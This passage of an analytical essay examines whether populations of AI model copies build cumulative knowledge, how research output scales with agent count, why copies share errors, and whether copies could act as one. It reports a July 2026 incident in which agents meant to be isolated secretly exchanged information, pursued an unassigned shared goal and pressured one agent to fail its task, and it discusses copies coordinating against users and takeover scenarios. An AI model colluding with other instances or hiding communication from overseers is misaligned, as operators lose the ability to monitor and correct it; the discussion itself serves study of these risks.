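The researchers then removed the agents, exposed the machines the agents had built to drought, pollution and storms, and scored how well those machines kept providing their services. The shared world without explicit culture scored 0.0446, about 25 per cent higher than the 0.0356 for independent search.

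In that comparison, the agents in the better-scoring world had an advantage because earlier machines were still standing and they could add what was missing. A town benefits in the same way from roads and wells whose builders left no instructions. The agents could not copy one another's programs, so they had no way to inherit a design directly. The comparison therefore shows that equipment accumulated, but it does not prove cultural learning, and the agents may have accumulated little knowledge.

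Other parts of the experiment come closer to cumulative culture. One agent built a device that switched on when humidity reached 0.35. Another copied its program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in a new device to compare the two. Envisioning reports that reuse began mostly when an agent saw an existing device, and less often through conversation. Explicit culture increased collaboration, but whether it improved the technology's performance depended on the measure and the length of time. Independent search remained competitive at producing the single best device. The researchers claim only a "bounded form of swarm advantage", in a passage quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes.

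A physics experiment provides better evidence that agents can build on one another's knowledge. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) describes agents searching for conditions that would make an exotic state of electrons more stable. The agents could check each result by calculation. Those that shared their findings outperformed isolated agents with the same instructions, quota and tools, and the researchers traced the largest advances through chains of earlier findings. But the researchers also credit the range of ideas that a group tries, and they compared swarms, one of which had 48 agents, with only two isolated agents. Some of the gain may therefore have come from having more agents rather than from inheriting knowledge.

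Passing on everything can reduce that range of ideas. *SwarmResearch* (2026) reports that when coding agents all see a stronger solution, they tend to abandon their own approaches to improve it. The fully connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment with human participants behaved similarly. *SwarmResearch* therefore lets each agent inherit code and a log of past attempts only from its own line of predecessors. A separate "shepherd" agent reads summaries of all the attempts, decides which lines to continue and passes selected findings between them. This preserves variety while letting good ideas spread, but it depends heavily on the shepherd's judgement and on scores that identify the ideas worth keeping.

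## How much more copies add

Running a thousand instances of a model instead of one might produce the same result sooner, or it might produce a result that one instance would never reach, however long it worked. Even if extra copies only save time, finishing sooner can decide a contest. If copies can together reach results that one cannot, a developer can make an AI population more capable just by buying more chips. The obvious test is to give a single instance much more time and see whether it matches the group's results.

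### How agents get in one another's way

Economists already had a way to measure how much time extra researchers save. Forethought sets out the growth equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers working at once, A is the level of technology and δ is how productive each researcher is. The number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The parallelisation exponent, λ, measures how well the work can be divided among researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Usually λ is below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, which economists call "stepping on toes".

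Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimated in 2026 that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Understanding AI quotes Ord as finding this very close to economists' estimates for human teams. For 10,000 agents, it gives:

10,000^0.5 = 100

10,000^0.7 ≈ 631

So 10,000 agents would do the work of about 100 to 630 agents that never got in one another's way. To finish a job in half the time, a developer would need four times as many agents if λ is 0.5, or 2.7 times as many if it is 0.7. The job would then cost 1.3 to 2 times as much.

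These losses are large, but they don't rule out very fast progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument requires a tenfold speed-up from AI research effort that reaches about 626 times the human level. If λ is 0.5, that effort would speed up progress 25-fold, which leaves some room for ideas becoming harder to find.

The value of λ also affects whether progress in AI can accelerate itself. If better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so that L grows in proportion to A, the rate of progress is proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). Growth is then faster than exponential only if λ is greater than β. A fairly small change in λ could therefore make the difference between an intelligence explosion and steadier growth.

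The economist Phil Trammell doubts that a fixed λ can describe very large groups. If λ never changed, adding researchers could speed up progress without limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he imagines a robot factory that hires any number of today's engineers. Its productivity will not have doubled ten minutes later, because the engineers have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. A project can use only a limited number of researchers at any given time, although better tools can raise that limit.

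### What teams of agents have achieved

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in groups of different sizes for the model's September 2026 system card. According to Understanding AI, results improved most between one agent and ten, and much less after that. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so extra copies beyond ten mostly saved time. They also could not make up for abilities the model lacked. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) that Opus 5.5 "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers", even though the company could run many copies of it.

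The physics agents that searched for a more stable state of electrons show a similar pattern. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* reports best scores of 16.3 for a swarm of 5 agents, 15.6 for 18 and 16.1 for 48 on one of the two theoretical models studied. The larger swarms did not score higher, but they reached a score of 2 after 0.4 and 0.3 hours, compared with 1.1 hours for the swarm of 5. On the other model, going from 5 agents to 18 raised the best score from 7.1 to 10.6, and going to 48 raised it only to 10.8.

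More agents do not always save time, either. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams of strong agents wrote better software than one agent alone, but cost three to seven times as much and usually took longer. Agents can duplicate work or make conflicting edits, and someone has to combine their work.

The best evidence that teams can do what individuals cannot comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research and Berkeley. The study tested copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 grid-based games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules, controls and aim by experimenting. The copies had no assigned roles but recorded their findings and failures in a shared log. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

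| Number of agents | Best of the agents working separately | Agents sharing a log | Separate agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 33 |

The improvement came from only a few games. In one of them, a single agent failed in all 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded in 13 out of 20. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference. An agent with a 4.6 per cent chance of success would fail 64 times in a row in about one series out of 20, but five such agents working separately would solve the game only about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the teams. Extra time does not explain it either, since a single agent given five times the usual number of moves never succeeded more than 10 per cent of the time on any level of that game.

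Another task was to pack irregular pieces into the smallest rectangle. One agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch as many occupied squares as possible, but its program was too slow to help much. A teammate read the suggestion in the log and wrote its own version, which was fast enough to try every rotation of each piece. A third agent made the program count contact with the walls too. They reached a score of 0.945 within three hours, while the best previous score was 0.894 and the best single Sonnet agent had 0.891 after up to 72 hours. This is cumulative culture on a very small scale, because each later agent improved something it could have received only from another agent.

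Park and colleagues also found conditions in which teams do not help. Five agents that shared one agent's budget of moves did worse than a single agent with the whole budget. On a set of command-line tasks where agents could not reliably tell whether they were making progress, two agents that communicated did no better than two that didn't. A better model can also make a team unnecessary. Five copies of Sonnet 4.6 solved 8 per cent of the games, but the researchers note that the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeds easily on the benchmark.

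A team can also handle a task that is too large for one agent to keep track of. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents planned routes across one or two floors. On one floor, the team usually took about as long as a single agent but met its target more often, in 39 of 40 runs against 32. With two floors, each agent in the team saw just one floor, while the single agent had to consider both. The team met both targets in 19 runs and the single agent in 9.

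### Ten teams of ten

Park and colleagues tested at most five agents together. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using 100. Its 12 tasks included speeding up programs for graphics chips and translating mathematics into a form that a computer can check. Each agent had 12 hours, and a program scored every attempt. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 agents working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent on all four tasks used for that comparison.

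If scores follow a bell curve, the best of N separate attempts has an expected score of:

μ + σ × a(N)

Here μ is the average score of one attempt, σ is the spread of the scores, and a(N) is how far the best of N attempts is usually above the average, in units of σ. The value of a(N) is about 1.5 for ten attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.9 for 10,000. Henrich's model has a similar term, β ln N, but a(N) grows even more slowly because a bell curve produces fewer extreme results than the distribution he used.

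Collaboration helps by raising μ. On one task, an agent working alone averaged 52.1 points, the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten averaged 79.0. But putting all 100 agents in one team produces only one attempt, so there are no others to choose from. Average scores also fell on all four tasks when teams grew from 64 to 100 members.

The results for the largest teams are uncertain, because the researchers ran only one to five teams of each size above ten. For teams of 64 and 100, the forum also listed only new and unread posts, which may have made earlier discoveries harder to find. The results for small teams are more reliable. On the task above, doubling a single agent's time from six to 12 hours raised the average by only 0.7 points, while having two agents work together for six hours raised it by 5.4.

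*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) reports that a team and a single agent both completed 73.9 per cent of simulated household tasks, even when the team had two to three times as much computing power. Teammates have little to discover for one another when the task is to find an object and put it in the right place. Small teams do seem able to achieve things that one instance cannot, but mainly on long tasks where they can check their progress.

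### The Navier–Stokes result

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours, which is a century of work for one instance. But if λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, the agents together worked only 100 to 630 times as fast as one instance, which would have needed about one to six years to do the same work. This assumes that one instance could have found the answer alone, which nobody has tested.

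Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. Understanding AI reports that he thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI had not tried it because such runs are so expensive. On Ord's estimate, 1,000 agents would have taken 12 to 18 days, which is still a short wait for a famous theorem. Brown judged that teamwork deserved less than a tenth of the credit, and his view carries some weight because he had more reason than most to credit his own field.

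How much credit OpenAI deserves is also disputed. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If the method came from people, the result would be weaker evidence of what thousands of agents can discover for themselves.

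### Naam's case against very large groups

Ramez Naam, who had argued years earlier that self-improvement faces diminishing returns, applied the argument to groups of agents in an October 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion. He grants that more agents can solve many problems faster but argues that they do much less to help AI solve harder problems. If output grows as a power of the number of agents, then doubling it takes four times as many agents with an exponent of 0.5, 32 times as many with 0.2 and 1,024 times as many with 0.1. Logarithmic returns are weaker still, because each tenfold increase in agents adds only the same fixed amount of output. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams shows logarithmic returns or something even weaker.

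Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually assume a much larger gain from extra copies. Naam points out that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's illustrative model assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues, including Hinton, assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4. Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, where AI token use per researcher grew by a factor of 124 while experiments per researcher grew by a factor of only 1.6. Taken at face value, those figures imply an exponent of about 0.1 (124^0.1 ≈ 1.6), though researchers must have spent many of the tokens on other work.

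Naam is probably right that a billion copies of a current model would be far less than a billion times as useful as one. But slow gains on a benchmark do not show that research will speed up equally slowly, because a score with a maximum of 100 has to level off, whereas λ measures how quickly a group gets through its work. In AI research, agents that run experiments sooner can also give their developer a better model sooner, even though the agents themselves do not become cleverer. Brown told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he did not expect a hundredfold speed-up in AI research any time soon, but did not rule out a threefold one.

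The best reply to Naam is that agents are still learning to cooperate. Brown said that earlier reasoning models had been trained to think alone, so messages from other agents interfered with their work. Developers have only recently begun to train agents together, so measurements from 2026 may be a poor guide to agents in 2028. If λ rose from 0.6 to 0.8, 10,000 agents would do the work of almost 1,600 perfectly additive ones, up from about 250.

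Better organisation already makes a difference. In an experiment from *SoL-Pi* (2026), agents tried to make a program run in fewer machine cycles. A single agent got it down to 1,333 cycles. A swarm using ordinary software only reached 1,366 and cost twice as much, while a swarm using more efficient software reached 1,127.

Agents can also learn how to divide work among themselves. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a Harvard system in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act. Agents that help solve a problem earn more, and those that repeatedly hinder the others may drop out. One group's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 15.9 to 57 per cent with practice, compared with 51.9 per cent for a single agent using the same model. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed the auction or other parts of the market. In One Useful Thing's *The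 Dot and the Swarm*, a writer who teaches management admits having wrongly expected that people would need to design such arrangements carefully.

This is a good reason to expect λ to rise, but not to expect it to reach 1. People have been trying to organise their work better for centuries, and Ord's estimate puts agents at about the same level as human teams. AI agents do have the advantage that new ones can start with everything their teammates know, and Trammell expects this to bring a large one-off improvement. After that, progress would depend on whether methods for dividing and combining research improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows. If they improve more slowly, an intelligence explosion would take longer, or research might speed up once without continuing to accelerate.

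### Why copies make the same mistakes

Copies of one model all have the same weights, so even when well organised they tend to overlook the same ideas, a problem that human teams mostly avoid. Two instances can answer the same question differently, since a language model normally chooses each word partly at random. But the weights set the probabilities, so an approach that seems unpromising to one instance will usually seem unpromising to the rest. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with just Einstein and Niels Bohr.

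Suppose N instances each estimate some quantity, such as next year's oil price, and a developer averages their answers. Let σ² be the variance of one instance's error, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two instances. The variance of the average is:

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N

The average of n independent estimates has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent estimates the N instances are worth:

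n = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If 10,000 instances have a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 10 independent instances (10,000 ÷ 1,000.9). The first 100 alone are equivalent to 9.2, and the total can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 10, however many are added.

Correlation matters much less when someone can check the answers and keep the best. If scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation, ρ, of 0.1, the best attempt's lead over the average is only about 5 per cent smaller than it would be with uncorrelated scores, because the lead is proportional to the square root of 1 − ρ. Large numbers of copies should therefore be much more useful for finding proofs than for forecasting prices or choosing a strategy.

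Checking does not help if every instance fails. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a simple model of this. Suppose each instance has a probability ε of failing a step, and that in a fraction ρ of cases all the instances succeed or fail together. However many instances there are, the chance that all of them fail cannot fall below ρε. If ε is 20 per cent and ρ is 0.1, the minimum is 2 per cent. At that minimum, a task with 50 such steps has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one that every instance fails.

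Nobody has a single value of ρ for AI systems, but the systems often give very similar answers. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

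Open-ended answers can be just as similar. Also in 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 different models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or, less often, to a weaver. Copies of a single model are likely to give even more similar answers.

Communication can reduce variety further. In the forum posts that Wang and colleagues analysed, agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. This helps a small team build on a good idea, but it can leave almost everyone in a large team working on the same one.

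### Restoring variety

Keeping teams apart is the simplest remedy, since the ten teams of ten could each settle on a different solution. It also worked for the partly connected human groups that Derex and Boyd studied. Developers can require variety within a team too. Park and colleagues told each agent to choose an approach that nobody else had claimed, and to keep at least one difference of its own if it later adopted a teammate's approach.

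This was useful when four agents spent 96 hours trying to make the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits accurately. One agent had a version of 1,993 bytes when the team's best was 1,970. It combined part of its own design with a teammate's, which brought the size down to 1,959 bytes. The teammate then reduced it to 1,957. The best program by a person was 2,461 bytes, and the best by four agents working separately was 3,160.

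A developer could also mix different models, which need not cost more. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* describes a mixed team of 17 agents that scored within 1.4 points of five strong agents and cost 70 per cent less. But Kim's results suggest that mixing will add less variety as models become more accurate, and a company may not want to rely on its competitors' models.

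Training could make copies differ more deeply. Neural networks are easier to change than human brains, so Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to create AI teams that think in more varied ways than human teams do. They could train instances on different material or let each learn from different work. Developers would then find it harder to merge what the instances had learned, so the instances would lose some of the benefit of being copies.

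## Whether a population of copies acts as one

Copies of a model that think differently may solve more problems, but they also have more to disagree about. An AI population could know more than humanity does and still lack the decisive advantage needed to override all opposition if its members worked against one another or its rivals soon learned whatever it learned.

No single agent owns human culture, and its most useful parts usually spread to rivals. Europeans learned about gunpowder from China and centuries later used it in wars against China. Yet humans came to dominate chimpanzees without acting as one. Nobody coordinated the farmers, loggers and hunters who reduced the chimpanzees' range, and the chimpanzees could not learn to do the same. A population therefore needs to act as one to defeat rivals who can copy it, but its members can compete with each other and still displace rivals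 who cannot. Whether AI systems would need to act as one to displace humans depends partly on how long humans can keep learning from AI's discoveries.

### Collective superintelligence and singletons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats a group's ability and its unity as separate. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Its members need not be cleverer than people. He imagines a planet with present-day communication technology but a million times as many inhabitants. They would make discoveries far faster than people do, and could be just as divided. *After AGI* describes a similar definition from Google DeepMind researchers, who count any system or collective of systems as superintelligent if it outperforms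 large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in almost every domain.

Bostrom calls a world order a singleton if it has one decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world government or a dictatorship could be a singleton without being especially intelligent. People who fear that copies of an AI will take over are imagining a collective superintelligence united enough to become a singleton.

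Bostrom suggests that closer links among the members of a collective could eventually turn them into one mind. Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's theory that a human mind is itself a society of small processes, none of which can think. Those processes are too simple to make plans, whereas an AI instance can pursue a goal for hours and come into conflict with another instance. A large group of instances is therefore more like the staff of a company than the parts of a brain.

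### Who can keep new knowledge

Four arrangements differ in who ends up with what AI systems discover.

| | Who holds new knowledge | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| One isolated system | The system, and anyone who can read its records | Its developer, or the system itself if nobody can tell what it has learned |
| Many copies under one operator | The operator, in logs, code and new weights | The operator can keep it from rivals, and instances might keep some of it from the operator |
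| Competing populations from several developers | Each developer has part of it, and everyone has what they publish | Each developer, until others find or copy the same thing |
| Mixed human-AI societies | People, companies, public institutions and AI systems each have part of it | Anyone whose part the others still need |

Hanson and Vinding doubt that an isolated system could get far ahead, because it would miss what everyone else discovers, even though it keeps its own discoveries to itself. Many copies under one operator are in a stronger position because they can pool their results while the operator decides what to share with outsiders. Knowledge still leaks out when employees change jobs, thieves copy files, or competitors train their own models on the outputs.

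Whether an operator's lead grows depends on how fast the lead pays off compared with how fast it leaks. Suppose that having a lead allows the operator to widen it by a fraction g each year, while rivals copy or rediscover a fraction s of it:

lead next year = lead × (1 + g − s)

If g is 50 per cent and s is 80 per cent, the lead shrinks by 30 per cent a year. If AI research raises g to 150 per cent and s stays the same, the lead grows by 70 per cent a year. Nobody has measured either number, and AI probably raises both, since it also helps rivals to reproduce results. Withholding a discovery gains little when leading developers are as close as Anthropic and OpenAI were in November 2026, when they released their proofs that VP ≠ VNP on the same day.

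Competition makes it harder for anyone to monopolise knowledge, but it doesn't slow the growth of AI populations. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, contrasts a virtual world of free agents with one that contains a single individual or a tightly controlled society. Hutter expects free agents to compete for computing power, and this competition to produce ever more intelligent agents. No single agency would control that world, and humans might not control it either.

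In a mixed society, people can withhold their labour, data or permission. Companies and governments then have to bargain, but only for as long as they cannot get the same things elsewhere.

### Shared weights and shared aims

All instances of a model have the same weights, but what each one tries to do also depends on its instructions, context and user. If a buyer and a seller each have an instance of Claude negotiate for them, the two instances will argue against each other, because training gave both the same tendency to serve their own users.

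Aims from training can also divide copies if each copy's aim is about itself. Copies that all aim to make a company succeed share an aim, but copies are rivals if each aims to get the highest score for its own answer. To act together against their users' wishes, copies would need an aim about the world that outweighed their separate instructions. Training could produce such an aim, because it can produce traits that appear in many contexts, as it did in the model that learned to write insecure code.

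Copies might cooperate even without a shared aim, because each can predict that the others will reason as it does. Take a game in which two instances each decide whether to cooperate. Both get 3 points if both cooperate, and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. Let p be the probability that they make the same choice. An instance that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's expects:

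points from cooperating = 3p

points from refusing = p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better if p, the probability that both copies make the same choice, is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Two copies with identical prompts may well exceed that, but different instructions and histories make a match less likely. Some decision theorists reject this reasoning and hold that an instance should consider only what its choice causes. It should then refuse, because refusing earns more whatever the other instance does (5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it refuses). Even exact copies that reasoned this way would refuse and get 1 point each.

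### Experiments on cooperation and conventions

In experiments, only some models cooperate well with copies of themselves. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of 12 agents, all running the same model, play a game in which each could give away some of its resources. The recipient got twice what the donor gave up, so everyone gained if everyone gave, but each agent could do better by receiving without giving. The most successful half of each generation stayed on, and newcomers saw their strategies. Over ten generations, groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous, while groups running GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. Claude's results varied widely between runs.

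Agreeing on an arbitrary choice is easier than cooperating, because nobody has to give anything up. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), Giordano De Marzo of the University of Konstanz and colleagues assigned each agent in a group one of two meaningless options. They then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree. With most models, the agents still tended to adopt the more popular option.

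The researchers found that the agents followed the same law as a standard model of magnets, in which atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. Let m be the majority's share minus the minority's share, and let k, the majority force, measure how strongly the majority attracts an agent. Then:

chance of choosing the majority option = ½ × (1 + tanh(km))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If the group splits 60 to 40, m is 0.2. With k at 2, an agent chooses the majority option 69 per cent of the time, which is more than 60, so the majority tends to grow. With k at 0.5, the agent chooses it only 55 per cent of the time, so the group drifts back towards an even split. The threshold is k = 1, because tanh(km) is close to km when m is small.

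The majority force weakens as the group grows, so each model has a group size beyond which agreement is practically impossible. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026, ScienceAlert) gives the limits as about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still agree at 1,000, the largest group in the study. De Marzo and colleagues found that the limit rises exponentially with a model's language ability, so current models may be able to agree in far larger groups.

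This is much less than running a project together, because the choices had no right answer and no consequences, and the agents did not have to divide up any work. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", but also warned that conformity alone can lead a population into a harmful state even if each agent is well aligned by itself.

Conventions can also emerge among agents that each see only part of the group. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli rewarded pairs of agents for choosing the same name. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, but whole populations settled on one name. They sometimes favoured a particular name even when agents tested individually had no preference. A committed minority could also overturn an established name. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, likewise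 reports that minorities can sway the collective outcome among AI agents. A population that acts as one might therefore follow whoever controls a small part of it, even if that person is not its operator.

### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged information during tests, and many of them worked towards a shared goal that nobody had assigned. Mother Jones reports that some agents gave up their own success to help the group. One noted that it should obey the collective, then tried to delay, and was apparently persuaded to do something that would make it fail its own task. David Rein of METR, who did not work on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI had "a complex mini-society of AIs living in its infrastructure."

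The incident is much better evidence of common purpose than the convention experiments are, because the agents had real work to do and some made sacrifices. It also shows that a group of agents can organise itself without the operator appointing a leader. But it does not show that shared weights were the cause. According to *Agency and Agents*, OpenAI's tests that year included experimental models as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the July agents were all trying to do well on the same test. People sitting the same impossible exam might also compare notes. Agents working for users with conflicting aims would have had less reason to cooperate.

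Farrell and Shalizi favour another explanation. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, they compare language models to the tradition behind the Homeric epics, whose singers improvised each performance from stock characters and situations. They suggest that an AI agent both tells such stories and acts them out in the world. On this reading, an agent that sacrifices itself for its comrades is playing a role from a very old story. They may be right about where the behaviour comes from, but the agents would then share those stories, and shared stories also help human groups act together. An agent's actions have real consequences even if it is playing a role.

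The agents built on one another's discoveries, but there is little sign that they created a lasting culture. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* denies that they had any culture, collective identity or sense of history. Each agent ended when it used up its allotted computing. *Agency and Agents* describes a similar exchange among agents earlier in the year, which stopped when OpenAI staff erased the shared record without realising what it was for. The July agents inherited a tendency to share information from their training, but they inherited none of the information in that record and had to start again from nothing.

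In that earlier exchange, OpenAI owned every server involved but did not know what its agents had been telling one another. This affects who can withhold knowledge, because an operator keeps control of what its instances learn only if someone reads and understands their messages. That becomes harder as the number of instances grows.

Public networks of agents have not produced a lasting culture either. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) observes that few ideas there last long enough to affect later behaviour. *Autoreflection* (2026) quotes a popular essay, posted under an agent's name, that compared AI minds to rain instead of a river because each instance comes from the same source but inherits no memories from the last. The writer may have been an agent, several agents or a person pretending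 to be one. TerraLingua's texts lasted longer because the researchers had designed its world to preserve them.

### A society of agents and people

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for one dominant AI. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) expect that general AI may arrive as a society of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any single model. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) made the historical case for this a few months earlier in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, arguing that past leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation and not from better individual brains. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, but the accounting system made the city more intelligent than any scribe.

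Evans and colleagues found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 reasoned by simulating an internal debate among several points of view, and that strengthening this debate made their answers more accurate. Developers had rewarded the models only for correct answers and had not trained them to debate. Evans and colleagues expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents or more, in groups that keep changing, so that intelligence grows "like a city".

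Evans and colleagues also think that today's alignment methods, which resemble a parent correcting a child, cannot work for billions of agents. Human societies do not rely on everyone being virtuous. A courtroom, for example, works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Evans and colleagues therefore propose institutions in which AI systems with different values check one another. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring algorithm for bias, and a court's AI might review risk assessments made by the government's AI.

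This is the cultural account applied to AI, and it fits the evidence that small teams of agents can solve problems that single agents cannot. But a society of agents may still serve one purpose if one company owns most of them and writes the rules that connect them. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes the DeepMind essay as placing the collective intelligence of agent networks in the "rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms" that link the agents. Neely infers that a named person must be accountable for those rules. Whoever can change the rules also has much of the power.

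Bratton and colleagues include the origin of multicellular life among the great social transitions. This analogy is less reassuring than it may seem, because it is at least as good a precedent for copies that act as one as for a city of independent minds. An animal's cells specialise and exchange signals, as agents do, but nearly all of them also carry the same genome, and their ancestors gave up independent lives to become parts of one organism. Cells cooperate so closely partly because most of them can pass on their genes only by helping the whole body to reproduce. AI instances with different users have no comparable reason to cooperate, but a developer could give them one by rewarding them only for what the whole group achieves.

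### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control of their civilisation even if AI systems never united. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could result from many separate decisions to let AI do what people used to do. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. About 60 per cent of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of output. Governments that needed soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers had a reason to build schools and extend rights. If AI does the work, that reason weakens, and organisations that replace people outcompete those that keep them involved.

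Culture has depended on people in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues argue that an idea can spread even if it harms the people who hold it, but if it harms them too much, their community fails and the idea disappears with it. This has roughly limited how destructive a culture can be. Printing still needed people to create, choose and adopt ideas, but AI could eventually take over all of these roles. Ideas might then spread because they were easy for AI systems to understand and repeat, whether or not they benefited people.

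Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so Sydney entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it was still mostly people who spread it. But the character passed between models with different weights and owners, though nobody had tried to preserve it. Accounts of the July incident could reach future models in the same way.

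*Memetic Capture* (2026) defines an extreme version of this process, in which AI agents gradually displace the ways people produce, choose, pass on and dispute ideas, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't recognise the change. Not all delegation leads to this outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely hand over decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

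The first steps might look harmless because the winners would still include people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's own views, describes a later stage. If human managers only slow a company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop using them. If that happens throughout the economy, markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

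Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out resistance and include only feedbacks that make the problem worse. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, organised for and against them, and changed their course. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps before it becomes powerful enough to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that people would slide smoothly into irrelevance. However, resistance would have to succeed in many competing countries at once, since any country that held back could fall behind those that didn't.

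Evans and colleagues and Kulveit and colleagues expect much the same world, with many agents, no single ruler and people taking part throughout, but they disagree about what would keep it working for people. Evans and colleagues rely on institutions in which different parties check one another's power. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that institutions have served people largely because they needed people to run. An AI can competently audit another AI's hiring decisions even when no human applicant can contest the result. A mixed society therefore protects people only if they keep some power that does not depend on their being useful, such as a vote that can overturn what the agents decide.
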